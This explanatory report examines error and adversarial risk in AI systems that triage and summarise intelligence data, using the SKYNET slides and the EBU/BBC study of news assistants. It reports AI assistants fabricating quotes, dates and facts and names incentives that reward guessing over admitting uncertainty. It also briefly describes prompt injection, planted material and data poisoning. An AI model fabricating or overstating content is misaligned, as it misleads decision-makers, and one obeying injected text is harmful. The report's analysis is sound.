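# Reliability and Adversarial Influence in AI That Summarises Intelligence

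## How bulk data becomes an intelligence summary

Intelligence services, armed forces and police forces collect far more material than their staff can review, including intercepted calls and messages, satellite images, informants' reports, news articles and social media posts. They use machine learning to sort it, and have begun to use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarise it. The minister, commander or detective who acts on a summary therefore depends on several programs. Any of these programs can make mistakes without outside interference, and an opponent who knows roughly how they work can try to cause mistakes.

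Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as delegation in *AI and Expertise*, an essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Decision-makers cannot sit in on another government's meetings, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret for them. An agency that uses a summariser delegates again, handing over some of the reading and some of the judgement about what is worth reading. "Summariser" here means the whole system that turns source material into a summary, including search and filtering as well as the LLM that writes the sentences.

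### From collection to delivery

Textbooks describe intelligence work as a cycle. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, divides the cycle into four functions: tasking (decision-makers setting out what they need to know), collection, analysis and dissemination. *Machine Learning for Intelligence* (Voutaz, 2025), a review for the Swiss defence procurement office, lists six by separating processing from analysis and adding feedback. The stages overlap in practice, and *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, proposes running collection, analysis and dissemination concurrently. Even so, a batch of material still has to pass through much the same programs and people.

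Suppose a government wants to know whether a neighbouring state is preparing to move troops to their shared border. In one week, its agencies gather 100,000 items that might be relevant, and 200 of them are.

Much of the batch is speech in a foreign language. A speech-recognition model turns each call into text, and a translation model turns the text into the analysts' language. Both outputs are estimates of what someone said, and most later work relies on them because nobody has time to replay tens of thousands of calls. If the speech model gets a village's name wrong, the error carries into every later step. When the parties encrypt their messages, analysts have no text and rely on metadata, the record of who contacted whom and when. Voutaz explains that analysts can treat this metadata as a network and watch for sudden changes.

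The next step is triage, which sorts the stream into items that go forward for attention and items that stay behind. A classifier, a model that scores each item for likely relevance, does most of the sorting, and the agency sets the score above which an item goes forward. If 1,000 out of 100,000 items pass, no person will look at the other 99,000, apart from an occasional sample.

An analyst now asks the system what the batch shows about troop movements. In a step called retrieval, a search program picks the passages that best match the question, perhaps thirty of them, and gives them to the LLM along with the question. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a US-Australian study led by the Special Competitive Studies Project, credits retrieval with better answers and a lower chance that the model infers something wrong from word statistics alone. But retrieval also filters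 the data once more, so if the search picks thirty passages, a decisive message ranked thirty-first has no effect on the summary.

The LLM writes half a page, and an analyst reviews it, ideally against the retrieved passages. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), also in the CIA's journal, argues that machine-written assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. But Hughes and colleagues point out that corroborating the output by hand can use up the time the machine saved.

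The text then goes to its reader through a secure website or a personal briefer. According to The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, the finished document does not include the alternative hypotheses the analyst considered or the source biases they weighed. With a machine-written summary, the reader also cannot see the 99,970 items that played no part in it. Provenance is a record of where a piece of information came from and what was done to it. It lets a reviewer trace a statement back to the call or post behind it, provided that every program along the chain has kept such a record.

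Losses add up along such a chain. If transcription, translation, triage, retrieval and writing each kept 95 per cent of the relevant facts, and their losses were independent, about 77 per cent would reach the reader (0.95⁵). Real losses are not independent, so the figure is only a guide. Hughes and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which a model's skewed output influences what the agency collects next, and the new, equally skewed data then raise the model's confidence in its predictions.

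### Why an LLM's output is a probable continuation

A learning algorithm sets a model's internal numbers, its parameters, from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. To build the triage classifier, engineers supply thousands of old items that analysts have marked relevant or irrelevant. The algorithm adjusts the parameters in small steps to narrow the gap between the model's scores and the analysts' marks. The finished classifier responds to whatever features were associated with relevance in those examples, including coincidental ones, such as the phone network that most of the relevant calls used.

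Developers train an LLM on enormous amounts of text, which software first cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on people's ratings so that it follows requests such as "summarise this".

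Writing repeats one operation. The model computes

p(next token | instructions, source passages, everything written so far),

the program picks a token, usually one of the most probable, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. Suppose a retrieved message reads "the brigade may leave on Thursday". Once the output has reached "The brigade will leave on", the token "Thursday" might have a probability of 97 per cent, and the day comes out right. The damage came three words earlier, where "will" was a likely word in that position and "may" was the correct one.

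A database query returns the stored entry or nothing, whereas an LLM generates a continuation of the text it is given. Retrieval puts the right record in that text, which makes words that match the record much more probable, but the model still generates its sentence rather than copying it. If no passage gives a date, the model still computes probabilities for the next token. A well-trained model will often write that the sources give no date, but it generates that statement in the same way as it would generate an invented date. Voutaz writes that generative AI "always delivers a result". Because the program may pick among several probable tokens, two runs over the same thirty passages can yield different summaries.

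### Terms for how well it works

Recall is the share of relevant items that the system finds. If the invented batch contains 200 relevant items and 160 of them are among the 1,000 that passed triage, recall is 80 per cent. Precision is the share of items that passed triage that are relevant, here 160 out of 1,000, or 16 per cent. Lowering the score needed to pass normally raises recall and reduces precision.

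A summary is faithful if the sources it was given support every statement in it. If a message reads "The brigade may leave on Thursday", a summary that changes "may" to "will" is unfaithful. A faithful summary can still be false or misleading, for example if it accurately reports a message that the neighbouring state planted. A statement that no source supports is a fabrication, often called a hallucination. An omission is a fact or caveat that the reader needed but the summary left out, and even a faithful summary can have serious omissions.

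The usual reference for the behaviour of whole systems is *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is now revising it. NIST takes its definitions from international standards. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions. A summariser that produces an acceptable digest of Russian-language text messages every morning for ninety days is reliable for that task, but this doesn't show that it would be reliable for Arabic phone calls. Robustness means maintaining performance across varied circumstances. For example, a robust summariser's recall might stay near 80 per cent when the lines are bad or the callers speak a dialect. Resilience means withstanding unexpected adverse events or changes, or degrading safely if that fails. If an opponent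 floods the channel with 50,000 junk messages, a resilient system might stop summarising, alert an analyst, and return to normal work the next day.

NIST adds that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Tuning a classifier closely to last year's traffic may raise its test score but make it worse at handling next year's.

### What the profession requires of a summary

Intelligence services had written rules for their analytic products long before LLMs, largely in response to past failures. Britain's rules came out of the Butler Review of 2004, which found that key judgements on Iraqi weapons had not properly reflected the limits of the underlying intelligence. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) published the current version as *Common Analytical Standards* (PHIA, 2025). In the United States, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National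 Intelligence (ODNI), binds all the intelligence agencies.

The United States and Britain both require analysts to show their sources. American products must describe the quality and credibility of their underlying sources, including possible deception. British analysts must keep a fully referenced version that footnotes the main evidence for each judgement and any evidence against it. Analysts must also separate fact from judgement, so that a reader can tell "a source reported trucks leaving the barracks" from "the brigade is preparing to deploy". An LLM produces both sentences by the same process and in the same tone, so the separation survives only if the designers build it in or the reviewer restores it.

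The third requirement is to state uncertainty, and the rules for doing so govern individual words. ODNI prescribes a scale of terms with corresponding percentages, and PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a British scale.

| ODNI term | Probability | Nearest PHIA term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | up to about 5% |
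| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

An event with a 40 per cent chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. A summariser that merges reports from both countries and keeps their original terms changes the estimate for some readers, and one that replaces "realistic possibility" with "likely" because it reads better raises the estimate above 50 per cent. Both countries also separate likelihood from confidence, which PHIA describes as how sound the basis for the estimate is. Reporting from a single informant may justify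 "likely" with low confidence. ODNI forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence, a rule that a summariser can easily break when it paraphrases.

Sourcing rules have started to cover AI. A US standard of December 2024 tells officers how to cite AI-generated reporting, classification models and generative systems when they draw on open sources, according to Federal News Network. But ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* applies to the types of product that agencies themselves designate, so it may not cover a machine-written digest for internal use.

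### Who uses these systems

On 9 April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further and described a report "written without human involvement", and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, called it fully autonomous. None of the three articles gives the report's subject or describes how the agency checked it, and a human may still have read it before it went out.

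Ellis also announced AI "coworkers" that will help draft key judgements, compare drafts against tradecraft standards, triage material and flag trends. Semafor reports a two-year target. Ellis insisted that the tools will not do analysts' thinking for them, but drafting key judgements comes close, because hurried readers take the whole message from those sentences.

Other agencies are at various stages of adopting AI. Osiris, a CIA-built platform that summarises open-source material, is in use across the 18 US intelligence agencies, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC*. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has put an LLM named ChatDIA on a top-secret network. It is now reworking ChatDIA for AI agents, programs that carry out chains of actions rather than only giving single answers, according to ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*.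 The same article reports that the FBI has 139 uses for AI and that an internal board reviews each one for risk. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wants to use AI to sift its data, and its cybersecurity chief expects work that takes days or weeks to go "much faster", DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the agencies to speed up buying AI, according to Collins (2026) in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*. In Britain, MI6 was already using AI in 2024.

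### The case for using them

The main argument for using AI is the volume of data. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Turns to Automation to Yield Actionable Intel Data* reports that the US military can collect more data than it can turn into usable intelligence. In their foreword to the CETaS study, the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee wrote of "drowning in data" and missing emerging risks as a result. Both national standards require analysts to draw on all available relevant information. Hughes and colleagues therefore conclude that an agency that chooses not to use AI risks breaching the principle of comprehensive coverage. They also cite an American estimate that AI could save one analyst more than 45 days a year.

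In the invented batch of 100,000 items, ten analysts who each read 200 items a day would get through 10,000 in a working week. If they chose at random, they would find about 20 of the 200 relevant items, whereas the imperfect classifier found 160. In practice, analysts go to known sources and search for known names, which narrows the gap but also steers them towards what they already expect. Automated triage may be no better in this respect. Hughes and colleagues concede that it can amount to searching the same part of the data repeatedly and leaving the rest unexamined. Under the standards, coverage means that the relevant information informed the assessment, so processing an item and then discarding it does not count as coverage.

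Two facts limit how far the study's conclusion applies. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned it, and its evidence came chiefly from about 30 interview and focus-group participants and an exercise with 16 senior officials. More important, it excluded attacks on AI systems. The argument that not using AI is a risk holds when AI is compared with an overworked human reader, but it doesn't account for adversaries who write some of what the AI reads. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, cites CIA director John Ratcliffe's view that no approach is risk-free. That is true, but it doesn't establish which risks an agency has taken on.

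### Three sources of failure

A summariser can fail on the kind of ordinary material its designers trained and tested it on, even when nobody interferes. Writing "will" in place of "may" is one such error, and the classifier's failure to flag the 40 relevant items is another. A large enough test on representative material will show how often these errors occur.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it now processes. For example, a neighbouring army can adopt new radios, or a war can bring refugees who add another dialect to the traffic. A classifier that scored well in spring can then do badly in autumn, even though nobody has changed it. The spring test result was accurate at the time but no longer reflects how well the classifier works.

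In adversarial influence, someone deliberately makes or alters material to change what the system outputs. The neighbouring state might plant false messages for the summariser to find, or hide text in a web page that the LLM treats as an instruction instead of as content to report (prompt injection). It might also slip material into the next model's training data (data poisoning). Average error rates are a poor guide here because the attacker looks for the inputs on which the system does worst.

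Suppose the neighbouring army changes its code words and the classifier's recall collapses. If the officers changed them as a matter of routine, the failure is distribution shift, however hostile they are. If they changed them because they had learned which words the classifier responds to, it is an adversarial attack. The intercepted messages would look the same in both cases.

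## Missed items and false alarms when sorting bulk data

Triage determines which collected material anyone will look at, and it produces errors even when no opponent interferes and the traffic has not changed. Voutaz observes that many intelligence questions amount to spotting rare, abnormal states in a mass of information. A classifier that performs very well by ordinary standards can still do badly at this because its targets are rare.

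### Why an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms

Suppose an agency intercepts 10 million messages a day and 100 of them matter. Its classifier has a recall of 95 per cent, so each day it flags 95 of the relevant messages and misses five, which nobody reads. Its false-alarm rate, the share of irrelevant messages it flags by mistake, is 0.1 per cent, so it also flags about 10,000 of the other 9,999,900. Analysts therefore receive about 10,095 messages, of which 95 matter, a precision of 0.94 per cent.

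This classifier sorts 99.9 per cent of messages correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would get 99.999 per cent right, so overall accuracy is a useless measure here. The important figure is the base rate, the share of relevant items in the stream, which is one in 100,000. Someone who concludes from a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate that a flag is almost certainly right has ignored the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

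Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, sets out the relation for American tools that predict violent reoffending, and it holds for any yes-or-no classifier. Divide recall by the false-alarm rate to get the likelihood ratio, LR. With a base rate of π,

precision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 / LR)).

The message classifier has a likelihood ratio (LR) of 0.95 / 0.001 = 950. For half its flags to be right, it would need an LR of 99,999, because the odds against a random message being relevant are 99,999 to 1. At 95 per cent recall, that means one false alarm in about 105,000 irrelevant messages. Pollanen's cases have a far higher base rate, about 3 per cent, so an LR of only 32 would make half the flags right, but the existing tools have LRs of between 2 and 6, according to published evidence.

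Precision measured on one stream therefore does not apply to another. In the border example, where 200 of 100,000 items were relevant, the classifier had an LR of about 95 and a precision of 16 per cent. The message classifier's LR is ten times higher, yet its precision is under 1 per cent because relevant items are 200 times rarer in its stream. A vendor who tested it on 1,000 relevant and 1,000 irrelevant messages would expect 950 hits and one false alarm, and could truthfully advertise a precision of 99.9 per cent.

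### Moving the threshold

The agency can raise the score a message needs to pass. How much this helps depends on how much the scores of relevant and irrelevant messages overlap. The figures below assume that both groups' scores form bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the example.

| False-alarm rate | Relevant found | Relevant missed | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
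| 0.001% | 68 | 32 | 100 | 40% |
| 0.01% | 85 | 15 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

Ten analysts who each read 200 messages a day can get through the volume in the second row but not the third. The number of analysts may therefore determine how many relevant messages the agency misses, whatever recall its policy requires.

Rescaling the scores does not improve this trade-off. Engineers often recalibrate a model so that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, but Pollanen proves that any rescaling that preserves the order of items leaves the LR at every threshold unchanged. Recalibration can still be worth doing, since an analyst will treat a flagged message marked "1 per cent" differently from one marked "95 per cent".

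A second filter does help. If an LLM rereads the 10,095 flagged messages, keeps 95 per cent of the relevant ones and lets through 1 per cent of the rest, analysts receive about 90 relevant messages and 100 false alarms. Precision is then 47 per cent, and the number of misses rises from five to about ten. This assumes that the LLM's errors are unrelated to the classifier's. A harmless message that the classifier wrongly flagged, such as a review of a film about a bomb plot, may well be harder than average for the LLM too.

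Collecting more data about each person can increase false alarms. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) models a system that checks people against 1,000 indicators, such as presence at a flagged location, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching each indicator, and so matches five on average. Because any 15 matches are enough, the system flags about 226 in every million innocent people. The probability of matching 15 indicators named in advance is far lower, about 3 in 10³⁵. If the agency doubled the indicators to 2,000 and left the threshold at 15, the system would flag roughly 83,000 per million by the same arithmetic.

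Pollanen concludes that beyond a critical scale no adjustment of the threshold prevents failure. The model doesn't quite establish this, because it contains only innocent people. With the original 1,000 indicators, a threshold of 20 would bring false alarms below one per million, but how many real targets would reach that threshold remains an open question.

### Why misses are harder to count than false alarms

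Analysts can count false alarms because they read them. Germany's screening of airline passengers provides a complete count. Police software compares passenger records with databases of wanted people and objects and with patterns of suspicious travel, using lists and rules rather than a learned model. The government's figures for 2025, in the Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), cover 176.9 million passengers, with frequent flyers counted more than once. The software generated about 247,000 cases. Staff checked them all and confirmed 100,406, or 41 per cent.

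The roughly 147,000 rejected cases equal about 0.08 per cent of passengers. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) cites an estimate with a similar error rate, in which a system that is 99.9 per cent accurate produces 500,000 false positives a year across the EU. Precision also depends on what the agency counts as relevant. Most of the confirmed German cases concerned wanted objects, and in 1,556 cases officers found a passenger wanted for arrest. If only those 1,556 cases count as relevant, precision was 0.6 per cent. A police unit with 100 posts can check 247,000 cases a year, but the invented message classifier would produce that many in 25 days.

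The German figures do not include wanted passengers the software missed. In the message example, the five missed messages are among the 9,989,905 that were rejected. An analyst who reads 10,000 of these at random has about a 1 in 200 chance of finding at least one. For a 95 per cent chance, the agency would have to read about 4.5 million.

A random sample with no misses is also weak evidence that a classifier has high recall. If the sample contains n items, it rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only miss rates above about 3/n. For a sample of 10,000 from a pile of 10 million messages, that still allows about 3,000 missed messages. The agency could find no misses in its sample whether its classifier's recall was 95 per cent or 3 per cent.

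Reading the messages that scored just below the threshold is a better use of time. Under the bell-curve assumption, four of the five misses are among the next 90,000 messages by score, so a random 10,000 from that band has roughly a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one. But this finds only misses that scored close to the threshold, and a relevant message in a dialect missing from the classifier's training data might score near the bottom.

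The standard remedy is to plant test items. Engineers insert messages they know to be relevant into the live stream and count how many the classifier flags. If it flags 190 out of 200, they can estimate recall at 95 per cent, give or take three points, without reading any of the rejected messages. That estimate applies only to messages like the planted ones. Testers write these from past cases or from their own idea of how a plotter talks, and the classifier has usually learned from those same cases. Patrick Ball, research director at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, raised the same problem about a real system. He told reporters, in remarks reprinted by Boing Boing (2016), that a model "will totally overlook" terrorists who differ statistically from the ones in its training data. An opponent who knows how the filter works can deliberately avoid resembling those examples.

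Relevant messages that the agency finds by another route are a useful check on recall estimates from planted items. If an informant's tip leads analysts to 20 relevant messages and the classifier had rejected eight of them, its recall on those messages was 60 per cent, even if the planted items gave a different figure. Such cases are rare, and they tend to involve subjects on which the agency already has informants.

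### How errors compound across steps

The 95 per cent recall above applies only to triage, and a message that passes triage can still be lost later, for example if the written summary omits it. If five independent steps are each right 95 per cent of the time, all five will be right only 77 per cent of the time. With ten steps, the figure is 60 per cent. For all five steps to be right 95 per cent of the time, each would have to be right about 99 per cent of the time.

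If the steps' errors are not independent, the result depends on how much they overlap. If each of the five steps fails on 5 per cent of messages, the share that all five handle correctly can range from 75 per cent, when every failure hits a different message, to 95 per cent, when all the steps fail on the same ones. The higher figure can be more worrying, because it may mean that one dialect or one bad phone line causes every step to fail. A whole group of speakers would then be missing from the summary even though the average looks good.

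The result can also fall below 75 per cent because engineers often measure each model on clean input. A translation model that is right on 95 per cent of accurate transcripts will do worse on garbled ones. Hughes and colleagues warn that when models act on data that other models generated, errors and biases can accumulate or interact in unforeseen ways. So it matters where testers plant their items. A typed message inserted just before triage tests only the classifier, whereas a recorded phone call inserted at the start tests the whole chain.

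### When the classifier chooses its own evidence

Hughes and colleagues warn that triage may keep searching the same data. This risk grows when the classifier's choices also determine what the agency labels and collects next.

Suppose the 100 relevant messages a day divide evenly between two phone networks, but the original training examples came mostly from the first. The classifier finds 48 of the 50 on the first network and 25 of the 50 on the second. Analysts label only what they read, so about two-thirds of the relevant examples for the next version come from the first network. The 27 missed messages are never labelled, so if engineers test the new version on the labelled file, the test omits them and recall looks better than it is. Managers then see nearly twice as many relevant messages from the first network and move translators and interception capacity to it.

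Each of these decisions is reasonable given the evidence the person making it has. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measures the base-rate effect in a working dataset that a detector assembled from its own selections. It relates the problem to pseudo-labelling, where a model trains on labels it generated and so confirms its own mistakes. Labels from outside the loop would correct the drift, but random reading almost never turns up a relevant message, so people have to choose neglected sources deliberately and read them.

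Heavier collection on one group can also increase false alarms within it. In Pollanen's 2026 model, two groups offend at the same rate, but the police watch one more closely, so its innocent members accumulate more recorded "risk markers" such as arrests. A tool that counts markers then flags more of these innocent people, and in one worked example its precision is six times lower for the closely watched group. The size of that gap depends on numbers Pollanen chose, and it would shrink if offenders in the watched group also accumulated more markers.

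### SKYNET

Intelligence agencies rarely publish their error rates, but one set became public in 2015, when The Intercept released slides from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In the slides, NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), engineers described a search for al-Qaeda couriers. They had metadata on about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan, with 80 features for each, covering travel and calling habits. They also knew of seven phones that belonged to couriers.

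Their test worked much like one with planted items. They trained a classifier on six of the courier phones and 100,000 random ones, which they assumed to be innocent, and checked whether it could pick out the seventh. They did this for each courier phone in turn. A first method, which compared each phone with the average courier, wrongly flagged 20 per cent or more of ordinary phones when set to miss half the couriers. A random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote, cut that rate to 0.18 per cent. The engineers then added phones they had found by searching reports for the word "courier", and the rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

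Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) pointed out that 0.18 per cent of 55 million is about 99,000 people. The lower rate gives 4,400. Nobody knows how many couriers there were, but if there had been 1,000, the classifier would have found 500 of them, and its precision would have been about 0.5 per cent at the higher rate and 10 per cent at the lower.

Both rates rest on little data. With seven known couriers, "half" means three or four phones, which is consistent with a true recall of anywhere from about 10 to 90 per cent. A rate of 0.008 per cent is eight phones in a test set of 100,000. When adding phones to the training set, the engineers had also kept only those with "interesting" travel patterns, so the new examples fitted the behaviour they already expected. The larger training set did slightly worse on a second measure, how near the top of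 the ranking the known couriers came.

The dispute began in earnest in February 2016, when Ars Technica suggested that the program might have mislabelled thousands of innocent people and contributed to their deaths in drone strikes. Ball called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic". Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* quotes him as saying that the assessment would be worthless if the NSA had tested the model on the records that trained it. The NSA did not do this with the courier phones, since the engineers held each one out of the training data when testing the model on it. It may have done so with the random phones used to calculate the false-alarm rate, because the slides don't make clear whether the training and test sets overlapped.

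The link to drone strikes is much weaker. The slides describe an experiment whose results are labelled preliminary, and they concern couriers, whom an agency might prefer to follow rather than kill. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* notes that the journalist Martin Robbins questioned whether SKYNET informed targeting decisions, and says such analysis was more likely one source among several. Even so, an unreliable lead can influence a commander who weighs it with other evidence.

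The NSA's evidence of success was that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance, where random choice would have produced fewer than one. That is a real signal, but the agency had selected those 21 phones itself, perhaps for the same travel habits that the classifier scored highly. Among the phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, whom the slides list as a member of al-Qaeda. He has "absolutely" denied this, according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. A reporter who travels to interview militants moves like a courier, so the classifier may have matched his travel to the pattern correctly and still misidentified him.

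The output is easier to defend as a ranked list of 500 leads for analysts to check than it would be as a list of 99,000 suspects. The shorter list in effect sets a very high threshold, and the engineers had no way to count the couriers who ranked below it.

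## Fabrication, distortion and omission in summaries

Even when a message gets through triage and retrieval, the LLM can change its meaning by rewording it. Suppose one of the thirty passages in the border example is a translated call in which an officer passes on a rumour: "According to one source, the 4th Brigade may move to the border once the fuel arrives." Each summary below contains one error.

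| Summary | Error |
|---|---|
| The 4th Brigade may move to the border once the fuel arrives. | Omission: the summary drops "according to one source" |
| According to one source, the 4th Brigade will move to the border once the fuel arrives. | Distortion: "may" becomes "will" |
| According to one source, the 4th Brigade may move to the border on 14 March, once the fuel arrives. | Fabrication: no passage gives a date |

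A distortion keeps a point from the source but changes its meaning. If a summary says that a rumoured action "will" happen, a commander takes the rumour for a plan. If the summary adds a date that nobody gave, such as 14 March, the commander may schedule troops around it. Sentences with these errors can read as well as accurate ones.

The categories overlap. No source supports "will" either, so on a strict reading the distorted sentence also contains a fabrication. The separate term is useful because reviewers find the two errors differently. A reviewer can catch "will" by comparing the summary with one sentence of the intercept, but has to check all thirty passages to establish that "14 March" was invented.

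The missing attribution is harder to classify. Every remaining word appears in the intercept, so a reviewer checking word by word would pass the sentence. But the intercept shows only that one source expects a possible move, and the summary now presents that possibility as the agency's own assessment. A strict reviewer would call the summary unfaithful as well as incomplete.

### Faithful summaries and true ones

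A faithful summary can be false even when nobody has planted false material, because its source may be mistaken or out of date. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025), a study in which journalists graded AI answers to news questions, reports that Microsoft's Copilot answered a question about bird flu by claiming that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Copilot's source was a BBC article from 2006. The officer's rumour could also be wrong, and then even a perfect summary of it would be false.

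A summary can also be true without being faithful to its sources. If the LLM invents the date "14 March" and the brigade does move that day, the sentence is correct, but nothing in the passages justified it. An agency that judged its summariser only by later events would count this as a success.

More commonly, an LLM adds background knowledge. It might say that the 4th Brigade is an armoured unit, which is true but not mentioned in any passage. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, point out that a check against the source alone treats such a remark as the same error as an outright invention. They argue that human writers more often add outside material deliberately, to give context, whereas models more often make it up. In their science-news dataset, human-written summaries scored below the average of five models when checked against the source alone,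 but their scores recovered when the check allowed outside knowledge.

For intelligence work, the stricter check is still better, because encyclopaedias can't confirm the date of a secret troop movement and the professional standards require analysts to show where a statement came from. An analyst who wants the armoured-unit remark in the summary can add a reference for it.

### Why models fill gaps

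The way an LLM generates text allows it to invent a date, but doesn't explain why an invented date would be more probable than the words "the source gives no date". Part of the reason is that, in the texts models learn from, reports of troop movements usually include dates and writers seldom list what they don't know.

Kalai and colleagues, researchers connected with OpenAI, gave another reason in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). In a passage that the EBU and BBC quote, they argue that "training and evaluation procedures reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". Suppose a test asks when the brigade will move and gives one point for the right date and nothing for a wrong date or for "not stated". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "not stated" earns none. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the guess has any chance of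 being right, so developers who choose models by such scores choose models that guess.

The remedy they suggest is to change the scoring so that it stops penalising uncertainty. If a wrong answer costs c points and "not stated" costs nothing, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − c(1 − p),

which is above zero only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of one point, guessing pays only above 50 per cent. With a penalty of nine points, it pays only above 90 per cent. A heavy penalty has its own cost, because the model will also stay silent about things it could have inferred correctly four times out of five.

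The record of AI assistants is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it. The assistants in the EBU and BBC study refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5 per cent), compared with 3 per cent in an earlier BBC round. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31 per cent in August 2024 to zero a year later, as they gained access to web search, and it linked the change to a rise in false answers. There may also be a commercial motive. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that Renata Krzewska, who heads the Polish readership-research company PBC, suggests users would look elsewhere if they saw "I don't know" too often. An intelligence agency can ask its supplier for a different balance between answering and declining.

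The argument explains fabrication better than distortion. When a model writes "will" for "may", the evidence is in the passage, so there is no gap to fill. The argument also concerns tests with right and wrong answers, while developers often train summarisers on people's ratings. Ratings would create the same bias if raters preferred summaries that looked complete, and a rater who hasn't read all the sources cannot easily tell a complete summary from one with invented details.

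### How journalists graded AI answers to the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, coordinated one of the largest tests of these errors, and the BBC led it. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. With each question, they asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. 271 journalists graded the answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They rated an issue as significant if it had a material effect, for instance an inaccuracy that could mislead a reader.

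| Type of issue | Share of answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Any of those below | 45% |
| Sourcing: missing, wrong or unverifiable sources | 31% |
| Accuracy, including direct quotes | 20% |
| Too little context | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% |
| Opinion wrongly attributed to the broadcaster | 6% of answers that referred to its content |

The EBU press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports a total of more than 3,000 answers, including 353 to optional local questions. The percentages are based on the other 2,709.

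The press release overstates the problem by equating the 45 per cent with misrepresentation, because an answer without a direct link counted as a significant sourcing issue even if its text was accurate. Gemini also raised the average, with sourcing issues in 72 per cent of its answers, compared with an average of about 18 per cent for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, about 34 per cent of answers would have had any significant issue. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy issues, at 18 to 22 per cent. An intelligence summariser works from passages supplied by the agency's own system, so the figures for accuracy and context are better guides to its likely errors than the headline figure.

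Each error in the brigade example has a real counterpart in the study. Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave three unreliable quotations. The BBC could not find two of them anywhere, and the third was a reworded version of a real statement. Gemini described a British law as making it illegal to buy disposable vapes, when the law banned their sale and supply. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, but omitted that researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of them in detail. A reader would infer that climate change had intensified 11 per cent of the events, when the share among those examined was 86 per cent.

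Summaries repeatedly left out the uncertainty in their sources. After the Myanmar earthquake, a US Geological Survey model gave a 35 per cent probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Perplexity described the range as officially unconfirmed figures, omitting the probability and the fact that the range came from a model forecast made just after the earthquake. Analysts' rules on stating likelihood and confidence exist to preserve this information.

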